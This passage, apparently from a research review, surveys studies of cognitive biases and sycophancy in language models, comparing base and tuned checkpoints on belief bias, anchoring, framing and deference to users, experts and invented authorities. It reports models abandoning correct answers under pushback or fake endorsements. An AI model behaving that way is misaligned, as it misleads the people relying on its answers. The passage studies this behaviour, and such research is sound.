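*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions, seemed to show that tuning was responsible for the biases. It tested belief bias and two biases in making choices. One was the certainty effect, which leads many people to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. The other was the decoy effect, in which adding an obviously inferior product changes which of two others people choose.

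One of their belief-bias scores measures how much more often a model accepts a valid argument when the conclusion is believable than when it is about invented things. The score rose with tuning from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5, from 0.01 to 0.26 in Mistral and from 0.00 to 0.21 in GPT-3. The certainty effect also grew in all three model families.

A low score in a base model is hard to interpret, because a model that ignores the content of a question can't show a bias about it. On the decoy questions, the base version of GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, regardless of its content. Itzhak and colleagues also scored base models by the probability they gave to each possible answer, but scored tuned models by the text they wrote. When the base version of Mistral was given a few unrelated examples in the right format before the question, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the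 level of the tuned version. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so the format explains only part of the difference. Still, tuning could have brought out a tendency that was already there, so the 2023 study did not settle where the biases came from.

### Swapping the instruction data

Three of that study's four researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), then designed an experiment to separate the two causes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* uses OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models with published instruction data. OLMo's data set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's data set, Flan, combines more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers tuned each model separately on each data set, a design they call cross-tuning. If biases come from instruction data, models tuned on the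 same data should have similar biases. If biases come from the pretrained model, OLMo and T5 should each keep their own pattern of biases whichever data set they are tuned on.

They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases. Changing only the seed shifted some scores considerably. For status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported a bias in either direction. Averages over the seeds were steadier, and for about two thirds of the biases they matched the original tuned models in direction, or to within noise.

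The average belief-bias scores for valid arguments were as follows.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | +0.08 | +0.10 |

All six OLMo models scored below zero for belief bias, and all six T5 models scored above zero. The OLMo models were less willing to accept a valid argument when its conclusion was believable, which is the opposite of the human error. Swapping the instruction data hardly changed this.

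To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, and asked whether points lie closer together when they share a pretrained model or when they share instruction data. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which for each point is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own group and b is the average distance to the points in the other group. The average over all points is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if the grouping means nothing. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Only the grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant.

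A finer comparison used separate scores for the individual scenarios. Grouping by pretraining still scored higher than grouping by instruction data (0.066 against 0.034), but this time both groupings were significant, so the instruction data also had an effect, though a weaker one.

### The pretrained model and its text

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases in language models. However, grouping the models by pretraining gave a low silhouette score of 0.104, which means that two models with different pretraining were, on average, only about 12% further apart in their biases than two with the same pretraining. Pretraining explained more of the variation between models than instruction data did, but left most of it unexplained.

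The base models' scores also complicate the idea that tuning preserves an existing bias. Before tuning, belief bias for valid arguments was close to zero in both OLMo (0.04) and T5 (−0.03), and clearly opposite biases appeared only afterward. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. This is possible, and would fit the persona experiment, in which pretraining text showed its effect mainly after matching post-training. But the two models might equally have no latent bias and respond differently to being taught to answer questions.

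Tuning affected the size of the belief bias. The original version of T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.50, while the researchers' own versions averaged 0.10, even though they did nearly as well on a test of general knowledge. To save money, the researchers had used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained a limited set of added weights.

The bigger problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining text. T5 has one network for processing the input and another for generating the output, and it was trained to fill gaps in passages, whereas OLMo was trained to predict the next token. They also differ in size and in tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. Any of these differences could affect how a model handles a syllogism. The experiment therefore suggests that the pretrained model is a source of bias, but it doesn't yet show that the pretraining text is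 the cause of that bias.

A replication with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B partly addresses this. Both are next-token predictors of about the same size, and other groups had already tuned both on Tulu-2 and on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Those groups trained all the weights, so the result doesn't depend on the tuning method that takes less compute. Grouping by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data.

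But the replication included only six models. There are ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even if the split by pretraining is the best of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The tuning recipes also varied between groups. Neither Meta nor Mistral has published its pretraining corpus, so if the text is responsible, outsiders can't tell which features of it are.

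Researchers could test this directly by pretraining the same network on different corpora, tuning every copy identically, and checking whether their biases differ by more than random seeds can explain. To test whether models learn the habit of reasoning or only the claims, they could use one corpus with many arguments that people accept because they like the conclusion, and another that makes the same claims without the arguments. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining on different corpora and dismissed it as too costly, which is fair for a model with seven billion parameters but less so for a small one.

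### Base models compared with their tuned versions

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave base and tuned models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's guess or worked examples with wrong answers, and counted how often a model that could answer correctly switched to the answer the cue suggested. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times, and the tuned version about 5,950 times. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 280 and about 7,150. Such large gaps seem unlikely to arise just because a base model that struggles with the format has fewer correct answers to switch from.

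Qwen2.5-7B was the exception among the five families, with 5,580 switches in the base version and about 3,680 in the tuned one. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. If that is the reason, the base model did learn to follow cues from its pretraining text, but tuned models had already helped select and write that text. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

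The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Gupta and colleagues measured how much bias models showed before and after tuning, whereas the cross-tuning study compared patterns of bias among models that had all been tuned. Tuning could make every model more responsive to irrelevant cues, while the pretrained model influences which cues have the most effect.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) follows one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training, which avoids confusing the effects of text with those of architecture. The researchers asked the model to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and then put the same questions in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The model kept the same favourite answer after the rewording (the monarch, in this case) on 9.8% of the questions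 after pretraining and on 12.6% at the end of post-training. Over the same period, favourite answers that depended on the wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9%.

This suggests that pretraining sets the more stable preferences and that post-training adds many superficial ones. But a model's fondness for monarch butterflies is little indication of how it handles evidence. If cognitive biases follow the same pattern, a benchmark that words each question only one way will mix stable biases with superficial ones and exaggerate the role of post-training.

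*SoundnessBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring a habit of judgment, since it tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. The base version of a Qwen3.5 model recognised 19.0% of the unsound proposals and the tuned version 19.2%, so instruction tuning can't be the main reason for their leniency. However, a more aggressive prompt made the base model reject almost everything, so that it caught 98.7% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 3.4% of the sound ones. The tuned version changed less. This large swing in the base model fits the repertoire hypothesis better than the idea that the model has a fixed optimism. The base model may also have learned from text written by chat models, as Qwen2.5 did.

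### Belief bias in recent models

Belief bias appears to be severe in weak models and almost gone from strong ones. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms. The best four, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, were less than two percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gap was 46.9 points. Two models were more accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

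Much of the variation, however, reflects how readily a model accepts any argument rather than how it responds to believable conclusions. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 cases where logic and belief agree are invalid arguments, while 58 of the 78 conflicting cases are valid ones. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly everything, including 84% of the valid arguments, which alone would produce a gap of about 43 points. The two models with reversed scores, Gemma 3 27B and an instruction-tuned Qwen3-Next, accepted too many arguments.

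*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaging the two. A model that rejects everything then gets a bias score of zero. Qwen2.5-32B still showed a strong bias. It accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one, and its overall score was 0.348. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the score dropped to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to write long reasoning traces, the score dropped from 0.213 to 0.014.

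Bertolazzi and colleagues found that in tuned language models, the direction of activity that separates valid from invalid arguments closely resembles the one that separates true from false statements. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. Ordinary text might well teach a model this overlap, since people seldom praise the logic of an argument whose conclusion they reject. But they examined only tuned models, so their results don't show when the overlap arose.

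### Anchoring, framing and the effect of reasoning

Language models can show anchoring without instruction tuning. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports mostly positive shifts, with a median of about seven percentage points, in six small open models, including GPT-2 and the base version of Llama-2-7B. The models could have learned anchoring from text people wrote, but a general tendency to repeat numbers from the context could explain it equally well.

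In recent models, the results depend heavily on the question. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number 1.5 times too high or too low and telling them that an unrelated random-number generator had produced it. The study's index is 0 if the number had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved in full proportion to it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to zero.

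Kraishan tested seven somewhat older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on management questions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. All seven showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.163. Those questions have no correct answer for the share of equipment, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the anchor is random.

Models are probably much less swayed by an anchor when they can already recall the answer. In preliminary checks, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall many of the true values, and a model that can do this doesn't need to rely on a random number. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when their answers are confident but wrong, and shift toward it when their answers are uncertain, even if accurate. A low anchoring score may therefore reflect confidence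 in an answer rather than a better habit of reasoning.

Some other classic errors have faded or reversed. In Jhang's tests, the current models used base rates almost correctly when the problem stated all the numbers. People rate a story's ending as more likely once they know it, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it slightly less likely when they were told the ending and asked to set it aside than when they were not told.

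The framing effect has reversed in several models. People tend to avoid risk when a choice is framed as gains and accept it when the same choice is framed as losses. Older models often showed the same effect. The original tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.35 and 0.44 in the cross-tuning study. Kraishan's seven models averaged −0.336, and all of them leaned in the opposite direction from people. This result was statistically reliable, though it is based on only five questions. The average for loss aversion was even more negative, but results varied too much across its five questions to support a conclusion.

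If models learned these biases by imitating people, they should err in the same direction as people. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed them past neutrality, in which case the present pattern would come mostly from post-training. Some of the human-like results may also never have been habits. Textbooks often describe famous experiments along with their results, so a model may know how people answer the original question without sharing the tendency behind their answers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines a single decision model, Jev, on a classic framing problem and an edited version of it. In the edited version, the framing effect reversed, and describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points.

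Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove these biases, although it helps with syllogisms. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases across 45 models. According to Kraishan, the reasoning models among them resisted framing better but did no better on other biases. Kraishan also compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly and found no reliable difference in the overall size of their biases. More reasoning didn't help Claude Haiku 4.5 either, the only model in Kraishan's study whose thinking ranged from none to several hundred tokens. A model can solve a syllogism by writing out a procedure that yields the right answer, but there is no such procedure for deciding how much equipment to allocate, so the model may reason from the anchor instead.

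## Prompt experiments on deference to expert and confident sources

An anchor drawn at random carries no information, so a model that moves toward it has made a mistake. Deference to testimony is harder to judge. If a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, a sensible reader should move somewhat toward B, but it is hard to say how far. Most experiments on deference count how often a model drops a correct answer after someone suggests a wrong one. That count depends on how much weight the model gives the suggestion and on how sure it was beforehand.

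### Lead, push and flip

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately. They gave models each multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a single sentence in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B". Both times they recorded the probability the model gave to each option letter. The model's *lead* is how far its own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log-odds:

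lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The *push* is how much of that lead the sentence removes:

push = lead without the sentence − lead with the sentence

A *flip* happens when the suggested option becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model has a lead of 1, meaning it gives its own answer about 2.7 times the probability of the suggested one. A push of 1.5 takes the lead to −0.5, and the model switches to the suggested answer. After post-training, the lead on the same question is 6, or about 400 to 1. A push of 3 leaves a lead of 3, about 20 to 1, and the model keeps its answer. The post-trained model moved twice as far as the base model, but it would look more resistant if we counted only changed answers.

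For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the push is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The cautious reader, who gave the witness at the bridge a ratio of three, has a push of 1.1, and the trusting reader, with a ratio of nineteen, has a push of 2.9. The push therefore reflects how much weight a model gives to testimony, while the lead reflects what it already believed.

Yao and colleagues tested thirteen checkpoints, each with seven or eight billion parameters, from five model families: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model, so there were four base models. The questions came from four sets, including an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. The prompts used forty sentences that each named an answer option but differed in the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the wording.

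Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy changed much less. Because of this larger lead, the post-trained models flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, even though the suggestion's push was at least as strong in most lineages.

Gupta and colleagues had found far more switches after tuning than before it. Yao and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible, but the raw counts point in opposite directions, and separating push from lead can't explain that. The two studies probably also differed in how they questioned base models.

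### The ranking of sources in base models

Ordering the sentences by average push gives each model's ranking of sources. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs from the ranking, such as a professor and a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked whether the same sentence had the larger push in each base model and its released descendant. It did in 196 of the 200 comparisons, which covered the ten pairs across five lineages and four question sets.

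This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the comparisons are easy, two of the lineages share a base model, and the order in the middle of the ranking changed. But if post-training had created the ranking from nothing, we would expect agreement in only about half the cases, so most of the ranking must have existed before post-training.

However, much of the effect has nothing to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not claim that B is correct, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B. Just reading the letter makes a model more likely to write it. A base model's training may even encourage this, since quizzes and conversations seldom single out one option for no reason.

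In the base models, a professor's opinion or the user's own added about one unit of log-odds above that baseline. The opinion of a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as a bare mention. Post-training raised the effect of the professor's and user's opinions to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 family. It also made the unreliable stranger's opinion count for less than a bare mention, usually by a small amount.

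Strong wording had opposite effects depending on the speaker. When users spoke for themselves, "I'm quite sure the answer is B" moved models more than "I think the answer might be B", and "I insist the answer is B" moved them most. But a professor or stranger who *insisted* moved models less than one who merely *said* the same thing. Writers often use "insisted" to report a claim that somebody doubts, as in "the driver insisted that the light was green". A model could learn from such sentences to discount the word, and the discount wouldn't apply to a user who says "I insist". Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would explain why base models already show the pattern, and it's hard to see why anyone would have trained an assistant to behave this way.

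In tests of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models were no harder to sway, but the source that swayed them most tended to change. The user swayed the smallest Qwen2.5 base model half a unit more than the professor did, while the professor swayed the largest half a unit more than the user did. In the Llama base models, the user's advantage shrank from 0.75 to 0.13 units as model size increased. None of these base models had been through post-training, so larger models apparently learn to favour experts from next-token prediction. They don't learn to discount the unreliable stranger this way, since no base model of any size did so, whereas the discount reached about four units in the larger Qwen2.5 chat models.

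### Pushback after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues also objected after the models had answered. The mildest objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no argument or alternative answer. To compare models fairly, they sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by the size of the lead.

Three of the base models gave usable replies and mostly kept their answers. When answers were grouped into fifths by certainty, these models abandoned at most 20% in nearly every group and almost none in the most certain group. The main exceptions were Qwen2.5's low-certainty answers and a question set with only two options. The post-trained checkpoints abandoned answers more often than their base models at every level of certainty. The released checkpoints abandoned more than half of their low-certainty answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. This tendency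 was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in Tülu-3 and increased it in OLMo-2.

Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. In a single prompt, the post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12 to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61 to 100%. The post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because a model that treated the reply as evidence should have kept some of the answers it favored most strongly. Qwen2.5's chat model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Base models also switched. Llama-3.1 did so on about half the questions, regardless of how strongly it favored its original answer.

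These results support the view that post-training adds something new in conversation, but they don't show that base models have good judgment under pressure. A base model tends to repeat what is already in the text, including its own first answer. It may also have learned that people in arguments rarely back down when asked only "are you sure?". In either case, it would be as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one.

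### When deference is rational

Professors are right about their subject more often than strangers are, so a model that ranks a professor above a stranger is not obviously biased. We would need to know how much weight the professor deserves to tell whether the model gives too much.

For a question with four options, this is easy to work out under a simplifying assumption. Suppose a source is right with probability r and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other three options. The likelihood ratio in favour of the option it names, against any other, is

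r ÷ ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

and the justified push is the logarithm of that.

| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio | Justified push |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.1 |
| 25% (guessing) | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.8 |

By this standard, the base models arguably gave the professor's answer too little weight. One unit above a bare mention suits a source that is right about half the time. The two to four units that some models gave after post-training suit a source that is right 71 to 95% of the time, which seems closer to how often professors are right. The models' clearer mistakes involved bare mentions and the stranger who is nearly always wrong. A bare mention should have no effect, and the stranger's choice of B should count against B, but none of the thirteen checkpoints moved away from an option that the stranger named.

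When there are only two options, a model should switch exactly when the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer, as Yang and Yeung (2026) point out in *Resist, Update, Reject*. A model that is 80% sure should switch if a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, but not if the source is right 70% of the time. Before any further training, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right decision in 64% of their cases. It did worse when a source's rank and track record conflicted. When a senior expert had an audited accuracy of 50% on similar cases, which is chance level, the model kept its own answer only 44% of the time.

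That deference is excessive because the prompt itself showed that the title was worthless. A model also defers too much when it gives way no matter how good its own reasons are, as most of the chat models did in the second turn. It would also defer too much if it counted five people who had read the same article as five independent sources.

A model can give a wrong final answer without having deferred too much. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available to the model at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Most of these experiments pick questions the model gets right and then attach a wrong suggestion, but the model has no information about how the questions were chosen.

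Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found the models' behaviour partly sensible. The models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models also behaved much the same whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, which counts against the idea that they were just trying to please the user.

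The same study shows that a low rate of deference is not necessarily a sign of good judgment. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions corrected wrong answers, so Opus 5 must have rejected many good ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that its answers may simply have had larger leads over the alternatives.

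### Levels of expertise in released models

Other studies from 2026 examined more closely what counts as authority, though only in models that had finished their training. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested eleven models on questions in maths, law and medicine, adding a line in which someone with one of four levels of expertise endorsed an answer. The effect of the endorser's expertise was clearest in an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on a set of medical questions fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the correct answer.

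Those last two figures imply that this model benefits from following physicians as long as they are right more than about 48% of the time. Real physicians would surely exceed that rate on medical licensing exam questions. The danger is a prompt that invents a physician to endorse a wrong answer, which here also made the model more confident.

The gradient was less consistent in other models. On the maths questions, Qwen-2.5-14B became 11.4 points *more* accurate when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues took the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and the endorsement line may have helped some models respond in the expected format.

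In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared how language models respond to answers attributed to experts, friends and other language models on yes/no questions. The endorsed answers were right half the time on average. When nine experts unanimously gave the wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, four models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the wrong answer came from nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also measure the shift in log-odds, which was 7.97 for nine wrong experts and 2.31 for nine wrong friends.

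Nine independent experts would justify even a shift as large as 7.97 if each were right just 71% of the time. The equivalent figure for the friends is 56%. Neither figure implies absurd trust. The prompt doesn't specify whether the nine experts reached their answers independently, so it's hard to say whether the model overreacted.

The trust a model reports in a source is a poor guide to whether it will defer to that source. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), somewhat older models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, but more often chose the algorithm when they had to bet on one or the other. This preference was weakest for predicting heart disease, where they still chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%.

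*When Truth Is Overridden* (2026) found that claims of expertise had little effect, with differences of at most 4.4 percentage points between levels of expertise. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) attributes this to prompts in which users described their own skill level, often in a field unrelated to the question. Anyone can type "I'm an expert", so there is some reason to discount the claim. A third party's professional title seems to influence models more when it fits the subject.

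### What authority changes inside a model

Joswin and colleagues also traced the effect through the layers of three chat models with eight or nine billion parameters. After each layer, they estimated which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the earlier layers, a wrong hint from a physician made almost no difference. At a later layer, such as layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the probability of the correct answer dropped sharply and the hinted answer became more likely. When the same hint came from a first-year student, the hinted answer usually did not overtake the correct one.

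Joswin and colleagues then trained probes on questions without hints to identify the correct answer from Gemma's internal activity. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that authority erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

That conclusion is probably too strong. A probe in the late layers may mostly detect the answer the model is about to give, and it would then fail whenever the model changed its answer, for any reason. One of the paper's examples suggests that the knowledge remains in the model despite the hint. Asked about the urine of a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma reasoned correctly that bicarbonate would be low, both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is high.

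Researchers also disagree about whether deferring to experts and agreeing with users are the same thing inside a model. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. They then identified directions in the models' internal activity associated with sources and with users, and removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced them by 11 and 42 points, respectively. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by about as much as removing the user direction did.

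Shapira and colleagues found more overlap between deference to users and deference to reliable sources. In each of two small chat models, they identified 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' mistakes and set them to zero. Afterwards, the models were also less responsive to experts and reference works, even when those sources were correct. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

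The two findings can both be true if models have a general mechanism for adopting claims, plus other mechanisms that depend on who made the claim. That would fit the prompt experiments, where naming any option makes the model somewhat more likely to choose it, and the size of the effect depends on the speaker. If so, training a model to stand up to users won't necessarily protect it from being misled by a false search result.

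### Scientific and spiritual testimony

An epistemic habit has to hold across subjects, but a sensible reader trusts the same person more on some subjects than on others. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how six released models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, weigh sources for scientific and spiritual claims.

One experiment attributed vague New Age statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people had found such statements more credible when they came from the scientist, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve tests and both sources about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, the spiritual leader's ratings fell in every test, and the scientist was rated higher in most.

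Another experiment tested how confidence in a belief changes when a trusted expert calls the mechanism behind it "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 1.13 points for scientific beliefs and 0.61 for religious ones. When models answered as those same people, confidence fell by a similar amount or more for scientific beliefs but barely fell for religious ones.

The third experiment gave the sources different track records. In an invented village, one forecaster had been right about the river in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Each then endorsed natural or spiritual explanations of other events, such as a fever blamed on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits from the burial ground. On a 100-point scale, five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credible when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the better forecaster's endorsement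 raised ratings by at most six points.

The models gave the spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with, so a worse record could hardly lower it. Guan therefore also had them answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits. The gap persisted in four of the five models and closed in Qwen3.5. For those four, at least, the track record seems to count only where it is relevant, since being good at predicting rivers is some evidence of understanding goat pens but much weaker evidence of understanding spirits.

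So a stable habit can be a rule about which kinds of success are relevant to which kinds of claim, rather than a fixed amount of trust in a type of person. The models also distinguished the two domains more sharply than people did, so their judgments don't look like a simple copy of the average person's.

Guan suggests two possible causes. Models may have learned from pretraining text that spiritual language usually comes from spiritual speakers and that religious writers treat mystery with respect. Or developers may have trained their assistants to be tactful about faith. Pretraining is a plausible explanation for the match between speaker and vocabulary, given how base models rank sources. The tendency not to count a mystery against religious belief looks more like trained tact, but nobody has yet tested base models with the same prompts.

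## Tracking sycophancy across training checkpoints

Researchers have tested base models far more thoroughly for agreement with users than for tact about religion, but the first two results conflicted. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models short biographies in which a user stated an opinion, followed by a two-choice question on the same subject. The models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion, and this preference grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. It was about as strong in models without RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, an early form of preference training) as in models with a lot of it.

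That is odd behaviour for a base model, because the prompt contains almost no information about the character labelled "Assistant". A model that has only learned to predict text should have little basis for predicting which side the Assistant will take. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned the behaviour from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

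Yao and colleagues recount that in 2023 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, where chance is 50%. The result held with a prompt closer to the original and with a different way of counting. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

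Some readers suspected that Anthropic's models without RLHF weren't pure base models, because in other work the company had first trained its models to behave as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Perez replied that this study had not used that step, so the difference remains unexplained.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, put the same opinion questions to PaLM, a family of Google models, and found that agreement with the user increased with both model size and instruction tuning. Agreement rose by 19.8% between the base models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. If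 so, part of the increase with size reflects better reading comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to defer to the user.

### Three open models, stage by stage

All of those models were closed, so outsiders couldn't examine their training text or intermediate checkpoints. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They tested every checkpoint on three benchmarks.

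SycEval uses maths and medical questions and presents the model with a rebuttal that names a wrong answer, sometimes backed by claimed expertise or an invented citation. The score is the share of these exchanges in which the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The opinion benchmark uses the questions from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT mostly covers personal advice and measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's assumptions.

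OLMo 3 7B had the following scores, in percent. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and 50% is neutral on the opinion benchmark.

| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The rows above show three of those four.

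The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in the case it comes from. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after preference training. SFT therefore still contributed the larger share, 12.7 of the 19.9 points gained, or a little under two thirds. In OLMo 3, the biggest increase on the same questions came from the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection with agreeing about politics.

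SycEval reports, surprisingly, that base models are the most sycophantic. This may be partly because its rebuttals name an alternative answer, which moved base models more than a bare objection did in the work by Yao and colleagues. The prompt may also contribute. In the version where the rebuttal followed the model's answer, base models had to continue a transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change.

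The overall SycEval scores also combine opposite changes in maths and medicine. In all three models, SFT reduced yielding on maths questions but increased it on medical questions. In Tülu 3, for example, yielding fell from 54.6% to 27.6% on maths and rose from 61.2% to 79.6% on medicine. SFT therefore did not simply strengthen or weaken one general tendency to yield. The difference may arise because a model can recompute a sum when someone challenges it, but has no similar way to check a medical fact.

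### Scoring the training data

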